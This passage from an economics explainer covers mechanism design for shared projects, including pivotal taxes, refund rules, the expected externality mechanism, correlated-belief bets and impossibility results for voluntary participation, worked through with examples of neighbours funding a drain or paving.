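For instance, if the three people would most like 1, 2 and 3 units, the group buys 2. If the designer divides each squared term equally between the two people it doesn't involve, the first and third people each pay 1/6, and the second receives 1/3. A yes-or-no project has no such solution, because max(0, v₁ + v₂ + v₃) has a kink at zero and can't be split into terms like these.

### Returning part of the money

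A group that can't return all the revenue might still return some of it. Martin Bailey in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo in 2006 proposed giving each person in a group of n people 1/n of the lowest total revenue that could have arisen from any report that person might have made, given the others' actual reports. People can't influence their own refunds, so honesty remains a best report. In *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) give the short proof that the refunds never exceed the revenue in total, since each of the n refunds is at most 1/n of the actual revenue.

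This works well when a group auctions an item among its own members. With bids of 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6, the winner pays 15. For each bidder, the lowest possible revenue given the others' bids is the second-highest of those bids, which is 12 for the top two bidders and 15 for the other three. Dividing by five gives refunds of 2.40 to each of the top two and 3 to each of the other three, so the group gets back 13.80 of the 15.

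On the lane, the same formula returns nothing. If Ada had said that the drain was worth nothing to her, it would not have been built and nobody would have been pivotal, so the lowest possible revenue is zero and so is her refund. If Ben had valued the drain at 250, as Ada does, it would have gone ahead even with any one of the three left out. Nobody would have paid the tax, so his refund is zero too. The same reasoning applies to Cora. Guo and colleagues prove that this refund is zero for every yes-or-no project with equal cost shares, if nobody's value can be below zero or above the full cost.

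More sophisticated formulas don't entirely solve the problem. Apt and colleagues prove that, for these projects, any Groves mechanism that avoids a deficit and collects less than the pivotal tax in one case must collect more than it in another.

With unequal cost shares, refunds can sometimes help without doing any harm. Suppose Ada would pay 80 towards the drain, Ben 20 and Cora 200, and that the drain is worth 190 to Ada and nothing to Cora. Their net values are +110 and −200. If Ben's value is low, Cora is pivotal in stopping the drain and pays at least 90 in tax. If his value is high enough to get the drain built, Ben is pivotal and pays 90. The revenue is at least 90 whatever Ben reports, so the neighbours can safely give him 30.

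Other researchers have looked for refund rules with the best worst-case guarantee, although these rules sometimes collect more than the pivotal tax does. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) reviews this work and adds to it. The rules are judged by the share of the best possible welfare that people are sure to keep, where welfare includes the money they save by not building. If the drain is worth 300 to Ada and nothing to the others, and they build it, the pivotal tax takes 200 and leaves a third of the 300. The best possible rule for three people guarantees two thirds.

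This measure makes the losses look small. With the neighbours' original values, building the drain is worth 360 in total, and not building it is worth 300, the money they keep. The pivotal tax leaves them with 270, which counts as 75 per cent of 360 but is 30 less than they would have had if nobody had suggested a drain.

Researchers know the best possible rule for groups of up to five. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) reports the rules for groups of four and five, which were found by a computer search with an exact check of the worst case. For larger groups of size n, Guo's earlier rule guarantees (n + 1)/(2n), which falls towards one half as the group grows. Guo's new rule is the first whose guarantee approaches 100 per cent for any values between zero and the full cost.

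The new rule starts from payments that would balance exactly if each person's hᵢ could depend on how far the reported total falls short of the cost. But the total includes person i's own report, which hᵢ cannot depend on, so the rule estimates the shortfall by replacing that report with one drawn from the others. It then estimates the error in that estimate, the error in the correction, and so on for several rounds. Finally, it adds a small charge to cover any deficit the remaining error could cause.

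The guarantee approaches 100 per cent extremely slowly. Guo acknowledges that it is informative only once the population reaches the thousands, and his formula gives a guarantee above one half only for groups of more than 100 trillion people. His earlier rule therefore has a stronger guarantee for any real group, although the new one may do better in practice than its proven bound.

### How much money large groups lose

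Tideman and Tullock thought large groups could afford to throw the revenue away because it would be tiny. A person is pivotal only if the total is closer to zero than their own net value, and with many people the total is rarely that close. Hellwig proves that when the cost grows in proportion to the number of people, the probability of any noticeable surplus tends to zero. He also derives Green and Laffont's earlier result that the expected surplus per person tends to zero.

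Neither result means that the loss is small compared with what the group gains by asking people how much they care. Suppose each of 10,000 people has a net value that is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and +100 dollars, independently of the others. The chance that anyone pays any tax is only about 1.4 per cent, but when the total is near zero, thousands of people are pivotal and the revenue averages about 83,000 dollars. Averaged over all cases, the revenue is about 1,150 dollars, or 12 cents a person.

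Twelve cents is a large tax relative to the gain from making the efficient decision. Compared with never building, that decision is worth about 2,300 dollars on average to the whole group, and the tax uses up half of it. A simple majority vote, which needs no tax, often picks the same side as the efficient rule and is worth about 2,000 dollars. A larger group would not change this comparison, because the total tax and both gains grow with the square root of the group's size.

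If people's net values average clearly above or below zero, the total moves further from zero as the group grows, and even the expected total revenue falls toward zero. But if everyone knows which side of zero the average is on, they can make nearly the right decision without asking anybody, so the tax is most useful to a large group that doesn't know this.

### When voting does better than paying

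The comparison with majority voting is the subject of Drexl and Kleiner's paper. They look for the rule that gives a group the highest expected welfare on a yes-or-no decision, counting any money that leaves the group as a loss. They consider only rules that meet these conditions:

- The rule is strategyproof and never needs money from outside.
- The decision depends on the reports and not on who made them, and it involves no lottery.
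- Nobody would do better by staying out and letting the others decide. This is weaker than voluntary participation, since a person may still be worse off than if the group had dropped the project.

Under these conditions, Drexl and Kleiner show that refunds are impossible, even if the decision isn't efficient. Whatever the others report, each person has some report that would leave nobody pivotal. They can find one by copying the strongest supporter or the strongest opponent, depending on which way the decision would go if they reported zero. In that case nobody pays any tax, so the group has no money for refunds. Since a person's refund cannot depend on their own report, it must be zero in every other case as well. (It can't be negative, because a person who doesn't care about the outcome would then stay out.)

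So any rule that takes account of how much people care loses money. The only rules that don't are qualified majority votes, in which the proposal passes if enough people say yes. In the lane example, the pivotal tax leaves the neighbours 30 dollars worse off in total than a majority vote would.

Whether voting is better on average depends on how values are distributed. Suppose that, given the others' reports, Ada gets the drain if her net value is above some positive cutoff. For her to report truthfully, the rule has to charge her exactly that cutoff whenever she gets the drain. Raising the cutoff slightly changes the decision only if her value is right at the cutoff, but it raises her payment if her value is anywhere above it. Drexl and Kleiner assume that, among people whose values are at least some amount, the share who are right at that amount never falls as the amount rises, and they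 make the matching assumption about losses. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all satisfy this condition. Then if raising the cutoff is worthwhile, it is worthwhile to keep raising it as far as possible, and if it isn't, the cutoff should go down to zero. Either way, the rule becomes a vote, because the decision depends only on who is for and who is against.

The best threshold depends on how much each side usually cares. If supporters gain G on average and opponents lose L, the proposal should pass when at least nL/(G + L) of the n members vote for it. In a group of 100 where supporters gain 10 on average and opponents lose 30, the threshold is 75 votes. If the two sides care equally, it is a simple majority. A voting rule can therefore reflect intensity to some extent, if the designer knows the averages in advance.

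In Drexl and Kleiner's example, two people have net values equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and +3. The efficient decision would be worth 1 on average if honest answers cost nothing. The pivotal tax takes half of that, leaving 1/2, while requiring both people to agree yields 3/4. The tax also takes half the value of the efficient decision when there are 10,000 people.

A group can do better than voting if it leaves one member's preferences out of the decision, uses the pivotal tax for everyone else, and gives the excluded member the revenue. Nobody can gain by lying, and the payments balance. If the neighbours exclude Ben, the total for Ada and Cora is +100, so the drain goes ahead and Ada pays Ben 50. The group keeps its full gain of 60. Excluding Cora works equally well, but if they exclude Ada, the other two reject the drain. If they chose the excluded neighbour by lot, their average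 gain would be 40. In Drexl and Kleiner's example with four people, this method yields 39/32, compared with 36/32 for the best vote. They rule it out because it treats people with identical preferences very differently, and they cite experiments in which people cared whether the result was fair as well as the draw. A large group might accept the unequal treatment, since only one person's preferences are left out.

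The pivotal tax is the best rule if the condition on the distribution is reversed, so that a few people care far more than everyone else. It also beats voting in large groups when the number of supporters is a poor guide to how much they care. Suppose 40 people in 100 support a proposal and the other 60 would each lose 50 dollars. If the supporters would each gain 200 dollars, the proposal is worth 5,000 dollars to the group, but if they would each gain 50, it costs the group 1,000. The vote is 40 to 60 in both cases, so no voting threshold gives the right decision in both. The pivotal tax leads to the right decision each time, and Drexl and Kleiner prove that in cases like this its cost approaches zero as the group grows.

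The condition about staying out seems to matter less than the others, since the numerical results suggest that voting is often best even without it. Strategyproofness matters a great deal, because a group that requires only truthfulness in expectation can make efficient decisions with payments that balance.

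## Payments based on the average effect on others

Under a Groves mechanism, a person's payment depends on how their report affects the others, and therefore on what the others reported. As a result, the budget cannot always be balanced. A scheme from the 1970s instead pays each person for the average effect of their report. Before anyone reports, the designer uses the common prior to calculate the average value of each possible report to everyone else. Each person then receives the amount for the report they give, and the others fund it in equal shares.

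D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (1979) that this scheme makes efficient decisions, balances the budget exactly and is truthful in expectation. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and to a chapter Kenneth Arrow published in 1979. Economists often call it the expected externality mechanism.

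### The formula and the proof

Let gᵢ(rᵢ) be the average total value, to everyone except person i, of the decision that follows when i reports rᵢ and the others are honest:

gᵢ(rᵢ) = E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x*)].

E stands for the average over the others' possible values, weighted by the common prior, and x* is the efficient decision given i's report and those values. In a group of n people, person i receives

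tᵢ = gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(rⱼ).

The payments balance because person i receives gᵢ and each of the other n − 1 people pays gᵢ/(n − 1) towards it. This holds whatever people report. Since gᵢ depends only on i's report, funding it gives the others no new reason to misreport.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that everyone else is honest. Person i's average payoff from reporting rᵢ is

E[wᵢ(x*)] + E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x*)] − a constant.

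The constant is the average amount that i pays towards the others' receipts, and i's report cannot change it. The first two terms add up to the average total value of the decision to everyone, including i. Whatever the others' values turn out to be, an honest report from i leads the group to the decision with the largest total, so no other report can give a higher average. This is the Groves proof with averages in place of actual amounts.

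When people's values are independent and vary smoothly, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that any other smooth rule that is efficient, balanced and truthful in expectation consists of this scheme plus extra transfers. The extra transfers sum to zero, and no one can change their own expected extra transfer by changing their report.

### An example with two people

Fay and Gus share a yard and are thinking of paving it. After subtracting half the cost, paving is worth either +30 or −20 dollars to each of them, with equal chances and independently of the other. They pave if their reports add up to more than zero, so they pave unless both report −20.

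If Fay reports +30, they pave for certain, which is worth 30 or −20 to Gus, an average of 5. If she reports −20, they pave only if Gus is in favour, which is worth 30 to him half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 15. The same figures apply to Gus's reports. Since there are only two people, each funds the other's whole amount, so the payments cancel if their reports match. If the reports differ, the person in favour pays the person opposed 10 dollars.

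Each expects to pay 10 towards the other's amount, which is equally likely to be 5 or 15. Their average payoffs are as follows.

| True value | Report | Value of the decision | Net payment received | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +30 | 30 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 25 |
| +30 | −20 | 15 | 15 − 10 = +5 | 20 |
| −20 | −20 | −10 | 15 − 10 = +5 | −5 |
| −20 | +30 | −20 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −25 |

A supporter loses 5 on average by lying, and an opponent loses 20. The two payoffs from honesty, 25 and −5, average 10 a person, so together Fay and Gus keep the full 20 that the efficient decision is worth to them on average. The pivotal tax would charge a lone supporter 20 dollars, which would use up half of that gain. (An opponent's payoff of −5 becomes a problem if people can refuse to take part.)

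With only two possible values, Fay and Gus could manage without payments by paving whenever at least one of them votes for it. Payments become necessary when values can fall anywhere in a range, as in Drexl and Kleiner's example of two people whose net values are equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and +3. Without payments, anyone in favour would report 3 and anyone opposed would report −3. The average effect of a report r on the other person is (9 − r²)/12, so in this case the scheme amounts to each person paying the other r²/12. Someone with value v who reports r gets the project with probability (3 + r)/6, and their average payoff is

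v(3 + r)/6 − r²/12 + a constant,

which is highest at r = v. The two people keep the whole average gain of 1, compared with 3/4 if the project needs both their votes and 1/2 under the pivotal tax.

### What honesty depends on

The designer calculated Fay and Gus's payment of 10 dollars from a prior in which each of them is in favour half the time. Suppose the true chance is 80 per cent and they both know it, but the designer still uses one half. If Fay is in favour and says so, she ends up with 30 when Gus is also in favour and 20 when he isn't, or 28 on average. If she claims to be opposed, then 80 per cent of the time they pave anyway and Gus pays her 10, which gives her 40. The rest of the time she gets nothing. Lying gives her 32 on average, so she does better by lying. With the correct prior, the payment would be 4 dollars, and honesty would give her 29.20 on average, compared with 27.20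 for lying.

They can't both lie all the time, because then they would never pave. One equilibrium is for Fay to be honest and for Gus to report −20 whatever he thinks. They then miss out whenever only Gus wants the yard paved, which happens 16 per cent of the time and lowers their average gain by 1.60 from a possible 41.60. The loss is small here, but the designer can no longer assume that Gus's report is truthful.

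Fay's honesty also depends on what she expects Gus to do. Suppose the designer's prior is right, but Fay thinks that if Gus were opposed, he would falsely report +30 half the time. She then puts the chance that he reports +30 at three in four. If she is in favour, she gets 27.50 on average by being honest and 30 by lying. Under the pivotal tax, she wouldn't need to consider what Gus might report.

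Finally, the proof compares average amounts of money, so it covers only people who are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average amount and not how much it might vary. In the original example, an honest supporter ends up with 30 or 20, while one who lies ends up with 40 or 0. Someone who dislikes risk therefore has an extra reason to be honest, but someone who enjoys gambling might prefer to lie.

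### When one person's value is a clue to another's

The proof also assumes that people's values are independent, so you can't infer anything about other people's values from your own. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition "rather restrictive", though they think it could be justified if a random process with known odds had assigned people their values. The assumption is hard to defend for neighbours on a lane that floods, because someone who would gain a lot from a drain has good reason to think the people next door would too.

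Suppose Fay and Gus are each equally likely to be in favour or opposed, but agree 90 per cent of the time. The designer now has to calculate the average effect of each report using what a person with that value would believe about the other. Someone who reports +30 receives 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25, and someone who reports −20 receives 0.1 × 30 = 3. When the two disagree, the one opposed pays the one in favour 22.

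If Fay is opposed and says so, there is a one in ten chance that Gus is in favour, in which case she loses 20 from the paving and pays him 22. Her average loss is 4.20. If she claims to be in favour, they always pave. Nine times in ten Gus is opposed and pays her 22, which leaves her 2 ahead, and one time in ten she loses 20. Her average loss is then only 0.20, so she does better by lying, even though the prior is correct. Her false report changes both the decision and the beliefs that the designer uses to calculate her payment.

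Dropping the payments would make Fay honest again in this case. *Bayesian incentive compatible beliefs* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1982) proves that when two people have two possible values each and this symmetric pattern of beliefs, some set of balanced payments works, whatever the values are. For other patterns, the group needs a more general method.

A rule that makes people honest, such as a Groves mechanism, leaves a surplus or a deficit that depends on the reports. The group can balance its budget if it can share out exactly that amount without giving anyone a new reason to lie. d'Aspremont and colleagues state a condition on people's beliefs, condition C, under which this is possible for every pattern of surpluses and deficits. They prove that every honest rule has a balanced version, whatever people's values and whatever the decision, if and only if condition C holds. Nearly all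 priors satisfy the condition when there are at least three people and a finite number of possible values, but with two people, only priors under which their values are independent satisfy it.

The method is easiest to follow when at least one member can learn nothing about the others' values from their own. Suppose Hana is such a member. She receives whatever surplus the rule produces and pays the others, in equal shares, the average surplus for the report she gave. If that average is 20 dollars, she pays 20 and might receive 90 or nothing. She breaks even on average whatever she reports, and the others' shares depend only on her report, so nobody has a new reason to lie. The budget balances exactly, but Hana bears the risk that the surplus is less than she paid.

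A group that needs to balance its budget only on average doesn't need condition C. It can use a Groves mechanism and charge everyone a fixed fee to cover the average deficit. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1982) prove that such a solution always exists if people share a common prior and have a finite number of possible values. But somebody outside the group has to pay the difference when the deficit is larger than average.

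### Betting on other people's reports

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that the designer can also use correlation between people's values to remove the advantage people get from knowing their own values. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, explains how this works and argues that it relies on an unlikely assumption.

Suppose Fay and Gus agree 80 per cent of the time. The designer makes each of them place a bet that pays 10 dollars if their reports match and loses 40 dollars if they don't. If Fay is honest and expects Gus to be honest, her bet is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 dollars on average. If she lies, it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30 dollars.

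Because liars now lose so much on the bet, the designer can charge people everything they gain from the decision. Anyone who reports +30 pays 30. Anyone who reports −20 receives 4, because an opponent loses 20 from the paving one time in five. An honest person therefore gets zero on average. A supporter who claims to be opposed gets, on average, 24 from the decision and 4 from the payment, but loses 30 on the bet and ends up 2 worse off. The designer collects 26 on average, which is the entire value of the efficient decision and as much as it could have collected if it had known both values from the start. It could then give Fay and Gus a fixed 13 each, so that even an opponent would expect to gain.

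d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that if condition C holds and no two of a person's possible values lead to the same beliefs, balanced payments can make people honest under any decision rule, even one that always picks the outcome with the smallest total value. They treat each report as a bet on what the others will report and use a standard formula that rewards accurate forecasts. The designer can multiply these rewards until a lie costs more than it could gain. By contrast, Roberts's theorem shows that only a narrow class of rules can be made strategyproof when there are at least three outcomes and people's values are unrestricted.

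These results are hard to square with how real institutions work. Neeman quotes Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who wrote that they "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". He also reviews several reasons why the bets may fail in practice:

- The stakes become enormous when the correlation is weak. If Fay and Gus agreed only 51 per cent of the time, a bet that cost a liar 30 on average would have to win 735 or lose 765. People who dislike risk won't want to place such a bet, and some couldn't afford to lose it.
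- People can cheat together. In the example where Fay and Gus agree 80 per cent of the time, they could arrange always to report −20. Each of them would then collect 14 dollars every time, at the designer's expense.

Neeman's own objection would apply even if people were rich, indifferent to risk and unable to collude. The bets work only if a person's beliefs about others reveal how much that person values the good. In his example, two people each value a public good at either 0 or 1, and each thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the other shares their value. Suppose the good costs slightly less than 1, so that it is worth having if even one of them values it. With bets, they can fund it whenever it is worth having, without either expecting to lose.

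Neeman then adds a third kind of person, who values the good at 0 but has the same beliefs as someone who values it at 1. These two people would judge any bet the same way, so bets can't be used to tell them apart. If both members of the pair hold those beliefs, each can claim to value the good at 0 and leave the other to pay, which brings back the free-rider problem. The loss shrinks as the third kind of person becomes rarer, but it disappears only if there are none.

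Which assumption is more reasonable depends partly on how theorists build the model. If people's beliefs come only from their own values and there are finitely many possible values, beliefs reveal values under almost every prior. But Neeman cites a result by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris that this no longer holds if the modeller gives each kind of person even a small chance of having a different value while keeping the same beliefs. Neeman's position seems more realistic, since Fay could have learned what Gus thinks about paving by talking to him, whatever she thinks about it herself.

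### Honesty without knowing the distribution

Both the bets and the average-effect payments require the designer to know what people believe about one another, which Hellwig calls "highly implausible". A designer who lacks this knowledge could look for a rule under which honesty is best on average for every possible prior. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2005 that this is equivalent to strategyproofness, because some priors leave a person certain of everyone else's value, and honesty has to be best in those cases too. So the group again can't have both efficient decisions and a balanced budget.

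Hellwig therefore requires honesty only for priors in which everyone's value comes from the same distribution, which depends on a shock that affects the whole group and that nobody observes. On the lane, the shock could be how bad the flooding will get. Once the shock is fixed, people's values are independent. This restriction excludes, for instance, a prior under which Ben is certain that Ada values the drain at 275 and Cora values it at 0, since their values have to come from the same distribution. Hellwig shows that a rule is honest for all the remaining priors if and only if it is honest for every distribution from which people's values might be independently drawn. He does not know whether requiring honesty for all these priors is weaker than requiring strategyproofness.

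Even so, no efficient and balanced rule that treats everyone alike can meet Hellwig's requirement when the drain might be worth 0, 50 or 275 to each neighbour. Averaging over the others' values doesn't help because the distribution could put nearly all its weight on one value. If almost everyone values the drain at 275, the case in which both of the other neighbours do so outweighs all the other cases combined, so honesty has to be best in that case taken by itself. This fixes the payments in that case. Now suppose instead that almost everyone values the drain at nothing and nearly all the rest value it at 275. The most likely case is that both of the others value it at nothing. A neighbour's report cannot change the decision or their payment in that case, so honesty has to be best in the next most likely one, in which one of the others values the drain at 275 and the other at nothing. This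 limits what the rule can charge in that case. Together, these two restrictions mean that the payments can't cover the cost when two neighbours value the drain at 275 and the third at nothing.

Hellwig says that a designer who knows the prior can extend the average-effect scheme to values that share a shock, by averaging the payments over the possible shocks. His proof of this is not convincing. The payments weight each shock by its overall probability, but someone who knows their own value would weight the shocks differently, so it isn't clear that they would report it honestly.

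The conflict between efficiency and balance disappears in Hellwig's model of an infinitely large population. Because no single person can affect the decision, nobody can gain by lying when the group asks everyone for their value, splits the cost equally and makes no other payments. In any real group, though, each report has some small chance of changing the decision, so without payments to discourage exaggeration, people would again do best to report the most extreme number allowed.

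## When people may refuse to take part

The payments that balance Fay and Gus's budget leave an opponent of paving 5 dollars worse off on average. If either of them can refuse to take part and keep the yard as it is, an opponent will refuse. Paying opponents more doesn't solve this, because no payments between the two can keep them both honest and willing to take part while they still pave whenever it is worthwhile.

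Paving is worth +30 or −20 dollars to each of them, with equal chances and independently, and it is worthwhile unless both are opposed. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose Gus is honest. If Fay reports −20, they pave half the time and she receives some average payment. If she is really in favour, she can make the same report and collect the same payment, and each paving is worth 50 dollars more to her than to an opponent. By lying, she gets 25 more on average than an honest opponent does. A rule that keeps her honest has to give a supporter at least that much more.
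2. An opponent takes part only if they expect at least zero, so a supporter must expect at least 25.
3. Fay is equally likely to be a supporter or an opponent, so she needs at least 12.50 on average, and so does Gus. Together they need 25, but the efficient decision is worth only 20 to them on average.

The shortfall is 5 dollars, and an outsider would have to pay it. The revelation principle implies that haggling or several rounds of offers could not remove the shortfall either.

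Suppose the supporter pays the opponent whenever they disagree. The opponent needs at least 20 dollars to accept the paving, but a supporter does better by pretending to be opposed if the payment is above 15, so no payment works. If paving cost an opponent only 10 dollars, any payment from 10 to 15 would work. With just two possible values, whether the conflict arises depends on the numbers.

If taking part is voluntary, Fay and Gus must sometimes leave the yard unpaved even when paving is worthwhile. The best they can do is hold a lottery when they disagree, with a three-in-four chance of paving. If they pave, the supporter pays the opponent 20 dollars. An opponent then breaks even, a supporter gains nothing by lying, and together they keep an average of 18.75 of the possible 20 dollars. But when the lottery goes against paving, both know they are passing up a gain of 10 dollars. If they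 could reopen the question then, the lottery would no longer keep supporters honest.

### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the best-known version of this result, for a seller with one object and a single possible buyer. A sale is efficient if the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They make these assumptions:

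- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval.
- The intervals overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both people are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility.
- Each knows their own value, but not the other's, when deciding whether to take part.

Under these conditions, no rule that is truthful in expectation and voluntary can always bring about a worthwhile sale without outside money.

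Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. A buyer with value v should get the object with probability v/100. If her value were a dollar higher, she could make the same report and gain an extra dollar whenever she got the object. Adding up these gains from a value of 0 to v shows that her expected gain must be at least v²/200 dollars, which averages 16.67 over all buyers. The same holds for the seller, so together they need 33.33. Efficient trade produces an average gain of only 16.67, so the subsidy must provide another 16.67, which equals the entire gain from trade.

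Without a subsidy, the best possible rule produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this result. Each person names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 40 dollars asks for 51.67, and a buyer who values it at 60 offers 48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 20 dollars. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail, but because these are the ones with the least to gain, the traders still keep 84 per cent of the possible benefit.

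The impossibility result depends on the assumption that values can fall anywhere in an interval. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is then efficient. Even a small chance of values in between makes full efficiency impossible, although a price of 2 would still capture nearly all the gains from trade.

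The assumption of quasi-linear utility also matters. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

### Why agreement fails in large groups

Larger groups find it harder to make shared decisions efficiently, whereas many ordinary ways of trading private goods become efficient as the number of traders grows. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision on which everybody must agree. They prove that if people's values are private and independent, then under very mild conditions the chance of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. This result contrasts with an argument, which economists trace to Ronald Coase,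 that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) also credits the result to Werner Güth and Martin Hellwig (1986) and to Rafael Rob (1989), who studied claims for compensation from a polluting plant. According to *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden 1997), Rob's version and Mailath and Postlewaite's both assume private, independent values, voluntary contributions, a balanced budget, and a project that nobody can be kept from using. The total cost must also grow with the group, so that each person's share stays significant.

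For example, suppose n households are deciding whether to pave their street. Each household's net value for paving is +30 or −20, with equal probability and independently of the others. The decision rule treats all households alike. Let Q₊ be the probability that the street is paved when a given household reports +30, and Q₋ the probability when it reports −20.

To be honest, a supporter must expect at least 50Q₋ more than an opponent, who must expect at least zero. The average household therefore needs at least 25Q₋. The decision itself gives the average household 15Q₊ − 10Q₋, and the payments add nothing because they sum to zero. So

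15Q₊ − 10Q₋ ≥ 25Q₋, or Q₊ ≥ (7/3)Q₋.

A supporter's report must make paving at least 7/3 times as likely as an opponent's report does. Since supporters and opponents are equally common, at least 70 per cent of households must be supporters, on average, when paving goes ahead. Paving is worthwhile whenever more than 40 per cent are supporters. As the street gets longer, the share of supporters settles near 50 per cent, so paving almost never goes ahead even though it is almost always worthwhile. With 10 households, paving is worthwhile 62 per cent of the time and can go ahead at most 24 per cent of the time. With 100 households, it is worthwhile 97 per cent of the time and can go ahead at most about one time in 15,000.

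This happens because a single report rarely changes a large group's decision. If the street of 100 households tried to pave whenever it was worthwhile, one household's report would change the decision only 1.3 per cent of the time. A supporter would pay only 39 cents to make paving that much more likely, while an opponent would need about 19.30 dollars on average as compensation. A supporter could collect the same amount by claiming to be opposed, so the rule would have to pay supporters at least 18.91 dollars to keep them honest. Since every household would have to receive money, an outsider would need to put in about 1,900 dollars for a project worth about 500 dollars.

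On this street, everyone can be nearly certain that paving is worthwhile. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that a yes is efficient, but the chance of a yes still goes to zero. The group can know that the total is positive without knowing who gains and who needs compensation. If everyone knew that each person would gain after paying an equal share, the group could charge equal shares.

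The conclusion also changes if the project's total cost grows slowly as the group gets larger. Suppose 10,000 people each value a project at anything from 0 to 100 dollars before cost, with all amounts equally likely. They value it at about 500,000 dollars in total, but a voluntary rule can collect at most about 2,300 dollars on average. If one person's report never changed the decision, the rule could not charge anyone more than the lowest possible value, which is zero. It can charge more only because a report occasionally does change the decision, and the total it can collect this way grows with the square root of the group's size. The rule can therefore build a project with a total cost of 1,000 dollars about 91 per cent of the time, but a project that costs 10 dollars a person, or 100,000 dollars in total, would practically never go ahead.

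Hellwig (2003), in *Public-Good Provision with Many Participants*, proves that voluntary provision approaches the efficient level as the group grows, if costs don't depend on the number of people and the efficient amount is bounded. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, extend this to costs that grow more slowly than the square root of the group's size. Their rules are strategyproof, leave nobody worse off and cover the cost on average. The designer needs to know only a few summary statistics about people's values.

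A designer who knows nothing about the distribution of values may do no better when costs grow with the group. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) considers a firm that judges each rule by its worst case, then by its next worst, and so on. In a large group with a constant cost per person, the firm's best rule is likely to provide the good only when nearly everyone values it highly. The same cautious criterion leads to efficient decisions in Kambhampati's models of auctions and of a seller with one customer. Because the firm wants profit, the result doesn't establish how a cautious designer who cared about the group's welfare would do.

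### Forcing people to take part

If the residents as a group can compel everyone to accept the outcome, the problem mostly disappears. They can hold a vote, pave the street if more than 40 per cent are in favour, and split the cost equally. The decision is then efficient, but if the street is paved, each opponent loses 20 dollars. A group with this power could also use it for projects that aren't worthwhile.

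If only a majority has to agree, the loss falls on everyone else. Suppose a plan for 100 households needs the consent of 51 named ones. Opponents among the 51 need 20 dollars each to agree, and supporters can pretend to be opponents, so all 51 must be paid about 20 dollars. The other 49 then pay about 21 dollars each, and those among them who dislike the paving end up 41 dollars worse off. Dearden reports Mailath and Postlewaite's general result that, for large groups, the burden on the minority equals the project's cost minus the sum of everyone's lowest possible values. On the street, that is 2,000 dollars.

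Whether people accept a proposal also depends on what happens if it fails. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) studies an agenda-setter who needs only some members' votes. It finds that the best amount of a public good may not rise steadily with the amount the group would have if it rejected the proposal.

Even a group that can compel its members to contribute has to decide which of them will. In *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) study a project that needs a fixed number of equal contributions from people who are either keen on it or less keen. They find that, for a range of weights on the two types' welfare, the best rule is a vote followed by a lottery that gives everyone the same chance of having to contribute.

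Suppose 100 people consider a project that needs 40 contributions of 100 dollars. If the vote passes, each person has a 40 per cent chance of paying 100 dollars, an expected payment of 40 dollars. People who value the project at 60 dollars vote yes, and people who value it at 20 dollars vote no. As in a majority vote, neither group has a reason to vote dishonestly. The rule needs no payments between members, but 40 people each pay 100 dollars for something worth at most 60 dollars to them.

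Making the keen people pay gives them a reason to hide their interest, even if it may seem fairer. Ledyard and Palfrey find that the more the planner wants to shift the cost onto them, the less often the project goes ahead. The lottery doesn't solve the problem of refusals either. They show that if people can refuse after learning their own values, a large group never builds the project unless everyone knows that even the less keen would accept the lottery.

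### Keeping out people who don't pay

A group can sometimes get people to pay without compelling them, by keeping non-payers from using the project. A park can have a gate, and a television channel can require a subscription. Someone who claims a low value then risks losing access, which gives them a reason to be honest even when their report doesn't affect whether the group builds the project.

In Norman's model, a simple rule is nearly the best possible for a large group. The designer sets a fee, builds the project if enough people agree to pay, and admits only those who do. This rule is strategyproof, never runs a deficit and leaves nobody worse off. Norman suggests this helps explain why private firms mostly supply shared goods that they can exclude people from.

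If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars and the project costs 16 dollars per member of the group, a fee of 20 dollars covers the cost, because 80 per cent of people pay it. The other 20 per cent stay out, although letting them in would cost nothing and they would gain 10 dollars each on average. The group's net benefit is 32 dollars per person, out of a possible 34.

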